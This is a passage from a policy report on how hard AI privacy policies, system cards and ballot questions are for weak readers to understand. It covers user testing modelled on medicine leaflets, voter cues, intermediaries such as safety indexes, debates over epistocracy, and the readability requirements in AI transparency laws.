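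The AI companies' policies had a median reading grade of 14.8 in 2023 and 15.7 in both 2024 and 2025. The median for ordinary software was 11.9 in 2000 and 13.2 in 2019, so the AI policies continue a trend that began long before chatbots. Tao and colleagues conclude that reading the AI policies takes the ability of an advanced university student, though they did not test any readers.

They measured vagueness as the share of sentences containing at least one word from a published list of hedging words, such as "might" and "sometimes". That share fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025, compared with 72% for ordinary software in 2021. Longer sentences are more likely to contain such a word, so this partly measures sentence length again. "Might" is also sometimes accurate, since a company that hands over data only when a court orders it to cannot promise that it will or won't. Still, a user who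 wants to know whether the company trains its models on her conversations needs a definite answer, and a policy can score well on a readability formula without giving one.

Tao and colleagues note that companies may add technical terms and descriptions to make their policies less vague, which can make them harder to read. Many of the policies also link to other documents on topics such as model training. Anthropic had 24 help articles on privacy in addition to its policy, and the policy's readability score doesn't measure the work of finding the right article.

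Researchers have reached similar conclusions about privacy policies in general. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (Adhikari, Das and Dewri, 2025), a review of 109 papers, reports that the policies require at least college-level reading, and that reading all the policies that apply to one person would take at least 181 hours a year. It compares the college level with an average American reading level of seventh grade. That average cannot be checked against the Survey of Adult Skills, because the survey's scores do not convert into school grades.

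No published study appears to have measured how hard system cards or safety frameworks are to read, either by applying a readability formula or by testing readers. Researchers have assessed them for other qualities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria for managing risk. One criterion is whether the company tells the public about its risks, and OpenAI's framework gets 75% for it. The score depends on what the company states and promises to publish, so a company could score well using language that only specialists understand. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, looking at how open they are and how far outsiders can check them.

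*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) comes closer to a reading test. In a small pilot study, people who work with AI completed three tasks comparing versions of a model's documentation. They reported which version they preferred for understanding the model and how much effort it took. The participants were professionals, though, and their preferences do not show that they understood the documentation correctly.

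### Testing a document on readers

Medicines regulators have more experience of this problem. Under European Union law, the leaflet in a medicine pack must "reflect the results of consultations with target patient groups", and since October 2005 companies seeking approval for a medicine have had to submit the results. The European Commission's 2009 guideline, which Kosovo's medicines agency AKPPM (2025) has reissued, describes the user test in detail. Companies may use another method if it shows that patients can find the important information, understand it and act on it.

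In a user test, an interviewer questions one participant at a time for up to 45 minutes. The participant has the leaflet exactly as it will appear in the pack, and may read all of it first. The interviewer then asks 12 to 15 questions, in a different order from the leaflet and in different words, so that nobody can answer by matching phrases. The participant has to find the information and explain it in their own words. The interviewer also notes where people get lost. After a pilot with three to six people, the company revises the leaflet until it gets satisfactory results from a group of ten, then tests it on ten more.

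The leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find each answer and 90% of those can show that they understand it. That is 81% of all participants, which the guideline expresses as 16 people out of 20. Every question has to reach that mark, so good scores on easy questions do not make up for a warning that people misunderstood. The 16 who succeed may differ from question to question.

*European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (Raynor and Bryant, 2013) applied this test to something much like a summary of a system card. When the European Medicines Agency approves a medicine, it publishes a long technical report on the decision and a summary of one or two pages for the public. Raynor and Bryant chose the summary for Bondronat, a cancer medicine, and picked out 19 important points. Ten members of the public read the original summary on paper, and ten others read a revised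 version.

Only 6 of the 19 points in the original passed. All ten participants found the passage about who had made the decision, but only one could explain it. Seven found the passage on the purpose of the report, but none of them understood it. In the revised version, which had new headings, bullet points, shorter sentences and everyday words in place of medical terms, 14 points passed. In tests on a computer screen with two further groups of ten, the number of points that passed rose from 6 to 16.

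Asking readers whether the summary was clear could easily have missed these problems. Most people who read the original paper version said they had no trouble with the language, and called it "fine" or "okay". People cannot report a misunderstanding they don't know about, and some may be too polite or embarrassed to admit they found a page difficult. The agency already had a patient with relevant experience review each summary before publication, but that did not solve the problem either.

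The study covered only one document, and its authors were from a company that carries out user tests. The groups were also small enough for one person to change a result. In the original version, nine people found the passage on who should not take the tablets and eight of them understood it, which counted as a pass. In the revised version, ten found it and eight of them understood it, which counted as a failure because the share was smaller.

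### Testing a summary of an AI model

A developer could test a summary such as the Hub's entry on Sonnet 5.5 in much the same way. The first step would be to choose the points a reader most needs. Someone outside the company should probably do this, because a developer that sets its own questions can make them easy. The guideline forbids trivial questions for this reason. The table gives four questions the test might include.

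| Question | Correct answer | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Has Anthropic become more or less worried that its models will act in ways it did not intend? | More worried. It raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low. | Taking "low" as a sign that the risk has fallen |
| In the test of factual questions, what did Sonnet 5.5 do worse than Sonnet 5? | It gave slightly more wrong answers. | Remembering only that it also gave more right answers |
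| Who decided that the risk was low? | Anthropic | Assuming that a government or an independent laboratory decided |
| You want to see the full results. What would you do? | Open the system card | Not realizing that there is a longer document |

Participants should see the summary where they would normally see it, which for many people is on a phone. The interviewer should record separately whether they found each answer and whether they understood it, because the remedies differ. The page may need better headings if people look in the wrong place, but a sentence that they find and misread needs rewriting.

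Tests of medicine leaflets exclude doctors, nurses and pharmacists, whose existing knowledge would hide the leaflet's faults. A test of a model summary should exclude people who work in AI for the same reason. Other participants may have read about the model in the news, so it would also help to ask a few people who have not seen the summary the same questions. If many of them answer correctly, the questions are testing something other than the summary.

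#### Finding weak readers

About 26% of adults in OECD countries have low literacy, so a random group of 20 people would include about five of them. The summary could pass even if four of those five failed the same question, as long as everyone else got it right. A developer that wants to know whether weak readers can use its summary therefore has to recruit enough of them to report their results separately.

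The guideline recommends including people who find written information difficult and people who don't use written documents at work. It suggests looking for participants at community centres, parent and toddler groups and places where older people meet. Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, uses the same pass mark, but its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* defines it as a share of "literate adults". A company that read this literally could leave out the people most likely to have trouble reading the leaflet.

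Education and occupation are only rough guides to who reads poorly. Raynor and Bryant allowed no more than two graduates in each group of ten, and seven in each group did not regularly use documents at work. But all the participants came from a database of people who had volunteered to test health information, and few people who dread reading are likely to volunteer for that. A short reading exercise before the interview would measure each participant's reading proficiency more directly. The interviewer would have to introduce it tactfully, and the guideline's advice to tell participants that the test is of the document, not of them, would apply here too.

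Online panels, which supply many survey researchers with participants, are a poor place to find weak readers. People usually join by reading an invitation, filling in forms and agreeing to written terms, and they stay by answering written questionnaires. Many weak readers will drop out along the way, and those who remain have had a lot of practice. As with refusals in the Survey of Adult Skills, giving more weight to people with little schooling can't fully correct for this. If the test is a written questionnaire, a wrong answer may also mean the participant misread the question.

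#### How far to trust 20 people

Small tests are good at finding faults but much less reliable for certifying that a document is easy to read. If seven out of ten people misunderstand a sentence, the writer should change it, whatever the exact figure for the whole population.

Suppose 65% of the public could answer a question from the summary. A sample of 20 would still include 16 or more successful readers about 12% of the time, enough for the question to pass. If 16 of the 20 succeed, the true share could plausibly be between about 56% and 94%. A good summary can also fail by chance. If 90% of the public could answer each of 12 questions, and results on the questions were independent, the summary would fail at least one of them about 41% of the time. In practice the same people tend to struggle with several questions, so that figure is only a guide.

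Repeated testing is also a problem because a developer that keeps making small changes and retesting will eventually pass, whether the text has improved or the latest readers happened to score higher. The developer should publish the number of rounds and the results for each question along with the final score. A larger sample for the last round, say 100 people with low literacy, would narrow the uncertainty to about eight percentage points either way if 80% of them succeeded.

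Cost is a reasonable objection to testing, but not a decisive one. Twenty interviews of 45 minutes take 15 hours, about the total time three people would need to read the Opus 4.8 card. The greater difficulty is that developers release models every few weeks. Medicines regulators face a similar problem with families of related drugs, and sometimes accept a company's tests of an earlier leaflet if the new one is similar enough. An AI developer could likewise test its standard layout and explanations thoroughly once, then run new tests when a summary covers a new kind of risk or reports unusually bad news.

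Readers also behave differently outside a user test. According to *The Role of Patient Information Leaflets in Meeting the Information Needs*, a report that drew on British focus groups, some people skim a medicine leaflet when they start taking the medicine, and others look at it only after something seems to have gone wrong. Participants thought the leaflets were there partly to protect the manufacturer legally. A user test can't show how many people would open a summary of an AI model. To find that out, researchers could give people a real choice, such as whether to let the model read their email, make the summary available, and count how many people open it.

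## Deciding who needs to understand what

If many adults cannot use dense text, and developers and officials explain AI mainly in dense text, then low literacy would seem to limit democratic oversight of AI. The argument rests on four premises:

- People influence AI through decisions that depend on written documents.
- Many adults cannot understand those documents.
- Weak reading, more than a lack of time or interest, keeps people from using them.
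- People who cannot read the documents have no other way to get what they need.

The Survey of Adult Skills provides good evidence for the premise that many adults cannot understand the documents. The other premises hold for some documents and readers but not others. Ballots are a good first case because voters have to deal with some text to take part, and officials count the results.

### Hard wording on the ballot

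Some voters fill in part of a ballot and leave a question blank, which political scientists call roll-off. In *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-Off*, Reilly and Richey (2011) compared the Flesch-Kincaid grade levels of 1,211 statewide American ballot questions from 1997 to 2007 with their roll-off rates. Voters skipped the harder questions more often. According to *Ballot measure readability scores, 2026* (2026) by Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections, readability had a stronger influence than any other factor in their model except whether the question was on a primary or special election ballot.

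This is weaker evidence about literacy than it may seem, because Reilly and Richey had state-level data, not records of individual voters. As the political science blog Good Authority pointed out, they could not show that the voters who skipped questions were poorly educated or spoke English as a second language. Well-educated voters may also skip a question about bond refinancing if they are in a hurry. Technical subjects probably attract both legalistic wording and little campaigning, and either could lead voters to skip a question. Skipping can even be sensible. In a 1996 model called "The Swing Voter's Curse", the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that a voter who knows little can do better by abstaining and leaving the decision to better-informed people who want the same things.

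Roll-off also doesn't count people who misread a question and answer it anyway. In a survey experiment published in 2015, Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan found that different descriptions of the same measure changed how many people supported it. The effect shrank sharply when people also saw campaign arguments or endorsements, so wording probably matters most for measures that nobody campaigns on.

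The best evidence that a reading barrier can change what a government does comes from Brazil, where voters once had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. Electronic machines let them use a keypad and see the candidate's photograph instead. In 1998 only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received the machines, so the economist Thomas Fujiwara (2015) could compare places just above and just below the cut-off. The machines reduced blank and spoiled ballots, mainly among less educated people, and increased valid votes by more than 10% of turnout. As the machines spread, states spent more on health care, and less educated mothers had fewer underweight babies. However, the machines helped these voters record a choice they had already made, which is different from helping them understand a policy.

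American ballot questions are still hard to read by the formula's standard. The titles of the 164 statewide measures in 2026 average grade 17, the first year of graduate school, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *2026 ballot measures are written at a graduate-school reading level, report finds* (2026), a Stateline news story about Ballotpedia's scores. The summaries, which many measures lack, average grade 15. Ballotpedia (2025) put the average at 16 in 2024 and 21 in 2025, so there is no steady trend.

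The extreme scores reflect punctuation more than how hard the text is for voters. An Idaho question about an official state gun scores at grade 5, and a Colorado amendment on the right to hunt and fish scores at grade 48. A single sentence of about 112 words, averaging 1.7 syllables per word, would score at grade 48. Splitting it into four equal sentences would lower the grade to about 15. Many voters would find the long sentence hard to follow, but grade 48 does not correspond to any level of schooling. Voters' reading ability also cannot be subtracted from these grades. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Are Your State's Ballots Difficult to Understand?* (2011) compared Reilly and Richey's results with an average American reading level of eighth grade, but the adult surveys do not support converting adults' reading ability to a grade level.

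The differences between states are more useful, because they suggest that officials can choose to write differently. Kentucky's questions averaged grade 22 in Reilly and Richey's study and grade 10 in 2026, although the earlier figure covers only seven measures. Colorado's average rose from 27 to 33. About half of the states have laws meant to make ballot wording easier to read, and Arkansas now requires titles at or below an eighth-grade level. In November 2026 Colorado voters decided whether to put such a rule in the state constitution. The proposal needed 55% of the vote (Paul, 2026, *Colorado voters will decide if ballot measures should be written...*).

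Voters may not be able to tell what a yes vote does even when a ballot question has a low reading grade. Center for Civic Design's *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence* recommends a title that introduces the topic, such as "Increasing funding for public schools", and a question about the result instead of the legal mechanism. Both help someone who has a minute in a polling booth, though neither changes the readability score much.

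### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. They sided with restricting development in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). By 13 November, voters had chosen the restrictive side on 46 of the 47 measures decided that year (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

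The wording made it easy for voters to make mistakes. A yes vote restricted data centres in some places and allowed them in others, so Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) had to sort every answer into "Restrict" or "Allow" before adding up the results. Even the news coverage simplified this. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that all 41 measures "would place restrictions" on construction, but some of the Illinois questions asked voters to support data centres, and a Nevada measure would have allowed them in one area.

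This mixture makes it possible to test a common theory that confused voters vote no because no usually leaves things as they are. Suppose 55% of voters want a ban, and one voter in ten on each side cannot understand the question. If those confused voters vote at random, the ban gets 54.5% and passes. If they all vote no, it gets 49.5% and fails. On a question where yes would allow a data centre, confused voters who all voted no would raise the restrictive side from 55% to 59.5%. If the theory is right, confused voters would have reduced the vote for bans and increased the vote against permits.

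Voters in the Ohio towns of Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua voted yes to outright bans, while voters in Illinois and Nevada voted no to questions that would have favoured data centres, so a general habit of voting no cannot explain both results. Most voters seem to have worked out which answer matched their view, though many mistakes could go unnoticed in a large majority. The results do not show whether weak readers made more mistakes, and nobody appears to have published readability scores for these local questions.

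Voters had help that did not depend on reading the ballot closely. In September, Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures planned or already decided for the year, 31 of them through citizens' petitions. Someone collecting signatures usually has to explain the proposal in person. The issues were also familiar. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a person can have a well-founded view about her electricity bill without reading about AI.

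Voters need to understand more when a measure is more technical. In Ohio, the bans in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury applied to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, a threshold that means little to someone who does not know how much a typical data centre uses. Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled votes for 1 December on two ordinances that authorised up to $50 billion and $5 billion in taxable industrial development bonds. McCauley notes that these were not direct votes on whether the developer could build its data centre. An opponent who relied on a neighbour's advice to vote no would know which box to mark, but might not know that the project could go ahead even if the ordinances were rejected.

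These votes support only part of the case against the literacy argument. They show that people can take a clear position on AI's physical presence in their town without reading dense text. But the votes didn't cover how developers test their models. Nine of the 38 measures Byrne counted were also only advisory, so local officials could ignore the results.

### Strong readers skip the documents too

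Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws forcing companies to disclose information usually fail. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and people have to notice it, read it, understand it and use it in a decision. Each step is difficult, and even someone who could manage one disclosure meets far too many in a week. Low literacy and numeracy are part of their case, but they think most people would ignore the documents anyway, because reading them is a poor use of time.

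Few people read licence agreements and terms of service online. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. In an experiment, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, an invented social network whose terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed this clause and another about sharing their data with employers and the government.

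When so few people open a document, reading skill can make little difference, and weak reading is not the main obstacle. Only two in every thousand software shoppers opened a licence. Suppose 44% of the shoppers were strong readers and only strong readers opened one. Fewer than one strong reader in 200 would then have done so, and the gap between the shares of strong and weak readers who opened a licence could be no more than half a percentage point.

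Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is strongest for documents people come across while trying to do something else, such as install an app, and weakest for documents about a decision that has already hurt the reader. It does not cover a letter that stops someone's benefit, for example, because most recipients will open it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider propose advice as the alternative to disclosure. People choosing a car seldom want the engineering data, and are happy to know which models a reviewer recommends. But someone still has to do the reading. Their criticism of disclosure therefore does not imply that developers should stop publishing system cards, because without them reviewers could offer only an opinion of the company.

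### Voting by cue

The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied what happens when voters rely on someone else's conclusion about a ballot proposal instead of reading it. In November 1988 Californians voted on five rival proposals to reform insurance. The sponsors included insurers, trial lawyers and a consumer group backed by the campaigner Ralph Nader, and the campaigns spent more than $80 million. The proposals were long and technical, and several conflicted.

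For "Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias" (1994), Lupia asked 339 voters leaving the polls in Los Angeles County how they had voted, what they knew about the details of each proposal, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on it. He reported that voters who knew few details but knew the industry's position voted much like those who knew the details, while voters who knew neither voted differently. Only Proposition 103, a consumer group's proposal that insurers had opposed, passed statewide.

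The insurers' position is a cue, a simple fact that lets someone infer which side to take without studying the issue. The cue was useful even though many voters distrusted insurers, because a driver who believed that insurers wanted higher premiums could still learn something from their opposition.

This is direct evidence that people who cannot read the documents have an alternative, but it has limits. Lupia surveyed people after they had voted and did not assign cues at random, so those who knew the industry's position may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they followed the news. He also measured whether poorly informed voters voted like better-informed ones, which would not reveal a mistake that both groups made.

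Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later argued in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that people can learn from what someone else says only if they believe that the speaker knows the subject and has a reason to tell the truth. That reason can come from shared interests, a penalty for lying, or a good chance that somebody will check.

Data-centre votes come close to meeting these conditions, because residents know that a developer wants to build and that their neighbours will have to live with the result. Most questions about AI models don't meet them. An AI company that supports a safety bill might want safer models, rules that burden smaller competitors, or a weak law in place of a strict one, so voters who know only that the company supports the bill cannot infer much about its contents.

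### How intermediaries turn documents into cues

Several groups now condense AI disclosures. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of openness about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. The researchers gather each company's documents, decide which indicators it meets and add up the points. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 58 the year before, but the researchers had since changed the indicators and added companies, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy.

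A reader at Level 1 could probably see from these numbers that IBM scored far higher than xAI. She might also conclude that IBM's models are safer, but the index does not measure safety, and a company can get points for publishing bad news.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, has a panel of experts grade companies on safety itself. Its December 2025 index covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. Nearly every American adult is familiar with school grades, so this cue is unusually easy to understand.

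A single grade also leaves out information. If areas are weighted equally, a company that gets an A for sharing information and an F for planning has the same average as a company with two Cs. Someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot about her health might care about neither area. Publishing the grade for each area helps if people look beyond the overall grade.

Commentators provide more detail and respond faster. In his post on the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, Zvi Mowshowitz could dispute a single judgement about risk, which is impossible with an overall grade. Other intermediaries can turn such a post into a news story or a question at a hearing.

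A model card for policymakers could give more detail than a letter grade while being much shorter than a 246-page report. It would cover what the model can do that earlier ones could not, which risks the developer found, who checked the results, where experts disagree and what decisions are open to government. The proposed Impact Assessment Card does part of this. Who writes the card matters as much as its format, because if the developer wrote it, a legislator would still need someone to point out what it had left out.

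#### When disclosure changes behaviour

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil looked at 18 disclosure policies for their book *Full Disclosure* (2007), on subjects from restaurant hygiene to toxic pollution. They describe a cycle with two steps, and a policy can fail at either one. First, people have to find the information useful, get it when they are choosing, and choose differently because of it. Then the organisation that disclosed it has to notice the change and find it worth responding to.

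Restaurant grades in Los Angeles are their best-known success. From 1998, restaurants displayed their inspection results in the window as an A, B or C, so people could see the grade before deciding whether to eat there. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. The health result has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) used more data and traced the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures in southern California. A grade that people notice and understand may change what businesses do to earn it without improving anyone's health.

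AI safety grades lack most of the advantages of a grade posted in a restaurant window. People don't see them when they open a chatbot, and may have to use whichever model their employer has bought. A job applicant cannot choose which software screens her application. The grades are more likely to influence companies that buy AI for thousands of staff, because these companies compare suppliers before signing a contract, and a developer would notice losing that contract. Low literacy is hardly an obstacle for such buyers, but the public's influence through them is indirect.

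### When delegation fails

Intermediaries can have interests the people who rely on them do not know about. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave their highest grades to many mortgage investments that later collapsed, while collecting fees from the banks that sold them. An AI evaluator that depends on developers for contracts or early access to models faces a milder version of the same pressure. Mandatory audits would not remove this pressure if companies could choose and pay the auditor.

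People can learn from openly partisan sources, as Lupia's voters did from an industry with an obvious stake. A reader who knows that the Future of Life Institute campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI can take that into account. The danger is greater when people follow their own side without looking at the proposal. In experiments by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003), American students who knew which welfare policy their party supported tended to favour it, whether it was generous or strict, even when it conflicted with their usual views. They believed that the policy's contents had persuaded them.

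Relying on too few readers can also be a weakness. If ten news stories about a system card all draw on one blog post, they reflect only one reading of the card. The false claim that 54% of American adults read below a sixth-grade level spread in much this way, and the number of respectable outlets that repeated it made it seem reliable. The danger is greater with system cards because they are longer and few people have the expertise to find an error.

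The public needs some way to check an intermediary without redoing its work. If the intermediary publishes the evidence behind each score, rivals can challenge it. A record of past judgements shows who has been right, and a second reviewer with different funding or politics makes mistakes less likely to go unnoticed. Weak readers, who cannot use a 40-page methodology, can use these signs if someone they know passes them on.

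#### Whether weak readers hear the cues

If weak readers have fewer connections to the groups that pass on cues, delegation may leave out the people who need it most. The OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* compares adults who have low literacy or numeracy with those at Level 2 or 3 in both. The table gives averages across OECD countries.

| | Low skills | Medium skills |
|---|---|---|
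| Feel strongly that people like them have a say in government | 16% | 18% |
| Have high trust in other people | 25% | 35% |
| Volunteered in the past year | 23% | 33% |

The gap in volunteering is the most relevant to delegation, because a tenants' association or parents' group can explain a consultation to its members and send one person to speak for them. In Germany, Norway and the United States, the gap exceeds 15 percentage points after adjusting for age, gender and migration background. It disappears in Finland and the Slovak Republic and reverses in Croatia, so weak skills do not always keep people out of such groups. Income, working hours and health may explain part of the gap elsewhere.

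Lower trust could make people less willing to rely on someone else's summary, but the survey asked about trust in people in general, not in journalists or regulators. The adjusted gap in trust is 26 points in Denmark, while Japan and Korea have no significant gap. The OECD suggests that people with low skills may live where trust is lower, or that skills help people build trust, but the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

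The near-equal figures for having a say, which researchers call political efficacy, count against the claim that weak readers feel uniquely powerless. They show little about how much power weak readers have, because people who are shut out of politics may not notice. Someone who never received an intelligible notice about a hearing, for example, may not know that she missed a chance to speak. The figures also leave little room for a gap, since more than 80% of both groups lack a strong sense of influence. And the average hides differences between countries. In 11 of them, people with low skills were significantly less likely to feel that they had a say, while Israel and Poland showed the reverse.

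### Whether weak readers should have less say

Even if cues led every weak reader to vote exactly as she would have after reading everything, people could still object to a government that explained its rules only in dense text. It would expect them to obey without giving them reasons they could use, and they could hardly challenge reasons they had never heard. This objection concerns legitimacy, the right of a government to make rules that bind people. It applies most strongly to official decisions about individuals and less to system cards, because developers do not govern their users in the same sense.

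The philosopher Jason Brennan starts from voters' ignorance and reaches a different conclusion. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he compares an electorate to a jury. A defendant has a right not to lose his freedom because jurors ignored the evidence or failed to understand it. Brennan argues that elections can also deprive people of their money, liberty or lives, so citizens have a similar right not to suffer the decisions of an incompetent electorate. He considers several forms of epistocracy, a system of government that gives knowledge more weight. Citizens might have to pass a test before voting, or get extra votes for passing. In another version everyone votes, answers a quiz about politics and gives details such as income and race. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had done well on the quiz.

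Brennan wants to test voters' knowledge of politics and social science, but a written test would also measure how well they read. AI might seem to suit his proposal, since few voters know what a safety evaluation involves.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who debated Brennan in *Debating Democracy* (2021), replies that a group's judgement depends on differences among its members as well as on how much each one knows. A result from the social scientist Scott Page shows how this can work. When a group averages its members' estimates of some quantity,

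error of the group = average error of its members − diversity of their estimates,

where each error is the squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from the group's own average.

In a hypothetical benefits system, software wrongly refuses 20 out of every 100 claims. Three officials each estimate 10, because they see only the cases that people appeal. The group's error is 10 squared, or 100. A claimant who knows many people who were refused joins them and guesses 40. Her estimate is the worst, yet the group's average moves to 17.5 and its error falls to 6.25. The members' average error is now 175, and the diversity of their estimates is 168.75.

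The formula is always true, but it does not prove that adding people always helps. If the newcomer had guessed 0, the average would have dropped to 7.5 and the error would have risen to about 156. Adding her helps when her mistakes run in a different direction from the officials'. Landemore argues for including everyone because nobody knows in advance whose experience a future problem will require, so a test that excludes one kind of person is risky. She would rather increase participation, for example through citizens' assemblies. Brennan answers that voters' mistakes often run in the same direction, in which case adding more voters doesn't cancel them out. Which of them is right about a given AI policy depends on facts that neither the formula nor the jury comparison provides.

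Weak readers have a particular claim to be in the group because low literacy is more common among people outside the workforce, who are also more likely to deal with benefits offices. Weak readers may therefore know how a system fails before anyone has written a report about it.

#### The American literacy tests

Some U.S. states have made voting depend on the ability to read. Connecticut adopted a literacy test in 1855, largely to exclude Irish immigrants. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters to read a section of the constitution, or to understand it or interpret it reasonably when someone read it to them. The alternative seemed to accommodate people who could not read, but it let the local registrar decide which interpretations were reasonable.

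Registrars used that discretion to keep Black citizens from voting. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the Supreme Court mentioned a white applicant in Louisiana who had satisfied the registrar by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". In 1898, Louisiana had exempted many white men from its test by excusing men who could vote before 1867, or whose fathers or grandfathers could. Black registration in the state fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900, though a poll tax and violence also contributed.

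Exclusion then made literacy worse, because people without the vote could not defend the schools that would have taught their children to pass the literacy test. The economist Suresh Naidu compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders and found that poll taxes and literacy tests each reduced turnout by 8 to 22%. The number of teachers per child fell by 10 to 23% in Black schools and did not change significantly in white schools.

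Congress suspended literacy tests for voters in much of the South in 1965, extended the ban nationwide in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. Since 1982, federal law has also let voters who cannot read or write choose anyone except their employer or union representative to help them in the booth. American law thus already treats difficulty reading as a reason to provide help.

Brennan could fairly reply that a corrupt test does not discredit an honest one. He also accepts that an honest test would at first exclude disadvantaged groups disproportionately, but denies that this would necessarily harm them. Voters often try to serve the whole country, he argues, and may not know which policies would help their own group. The Southern schools are a serious counterexample to that claim. Honest people would also have to write the test, and those in power would have a strong reason to choose questions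 their supporters could answer. Rewriting a ballot question or reading it aloud is a small burden compared with that risk.

### Matching readers to decisions

Nobody needs to understand everything about an AI system. One can work out what a particular reader needs to know by listing the choices open to her and asking which facts would change her decision. A voter who would oppose a data centre however much electricity it used needs to know whether a yes vote approves or blocks it, but she doesn't need to know what a megawatt is.

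| Reader | Decision | Minimum to understand | Best channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | Vote yes, vote no or leave the question blank | What each answer would do, who supports and opposes it, and whether the result is binding | A short question about results, with named endorsements and a spoken version |
| Person refused a benefit | Accept the decision, correct a fact or appeal | What the office decided and why, which facts it used, the deadline, and where to get help | A short personal letter, followed by a conversation with an independent adviser |
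| Parent | Allow a child to use an AI product, limit it or refuse | What the product does, the main risks at the child's age, what happens to the child's data, and how to change settings or opt out | A conversation at school or with a children's charity, with a one-page guide to keep |
| Journalist | Report a claim, investigate it or leave it | What has changed since the last model, who ran the tests, what evidence supports the conclusions, and what is missing | The full documents and underlying results, plus access to company staff and outside critics |
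| Legislator | Support, amend or oppose a rule, or ask for more evidence | Who faces the risk, how strong the evidence is, what each option would do, and where experts disagree | A short briefing from non-partisan staff, with the full documents behind it and hearings to test it |

The voter and the parent can often rely on the conclusions of someone they trust, but the person refused a benefit cannot, because no index or newspaper reports whether the office recorded her income correctly. An adviser can read the letter to her and explain it, but she has to recognise the mistake. If an office has money to improve only one kind of document, there is a stronger case for improving letters like hers than summaries of system cards. The journalist and the legislator need more detail than the others, and would lose some of it if developers replaced the full system card with a version that everyone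 could read.

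## What the law requires of notices and explanations

Most laws on AI safety reports require only that the reports be published. Laws on personal data and on decisions about individuals usually also require wording that the intended readers can understand, but hardly any of them require testing the text on readers.

Two European Union laws matter most here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risks. Under the Act, a system's developer is the "provider" and an organisation that uses the system is the "deployer". Many systems that help to decide on jobs, loans and public benefits are classed as high-risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the "digital omnibus", a package of changes meant to cut the cost of compliance. In the United States, most of the rules come from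 individual states.

| Addressee | Law | Standard for the text | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | California, SB 53 | Clear and conspicuous publication | State attorney general | In force |
| General public | New York, RAISE Act | Publication | State authorities | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| General public | AI Act, Article 50 | Clear and distinguishable | Mainly national authorities | In force since 2 August 2026 |
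| People whose data a company uses | GDPR, Article 12 | Intelligible, in clear and plain language | National data protection authorities | In force |
| Person affected by a decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Clear and meaningful | National authorities | Formally in force, with little practical effect yet |
| Person affected by a decision | Colorado, SB 26-189 | Plain language | State attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |
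| Deployer | AI Act, Article 13 | Comprehensible to deployers | National authorities | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Regulator | EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Complete documentation | The EU's AI Office | In operation |
| Regulator and auditor | Illinois, SB 315 | Evidence for an annual audit | Independent auditors | Audits start in 2028 |

### Texts for the general public

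California's SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful models. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to "clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. The report must include summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

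SB 53 sets no readability standard. California Assembly staff noted in their analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The law does not define "clearly and conspicuously", and California's law on automatic subscription renewals defines that phrase by type size, contrast and other features that catch the eye, rather than by how easy the wording is to understand. A developer also complies if it puts the required information in a larger document such as a system card, so the summaries can appear anywhere in a 246-page report.

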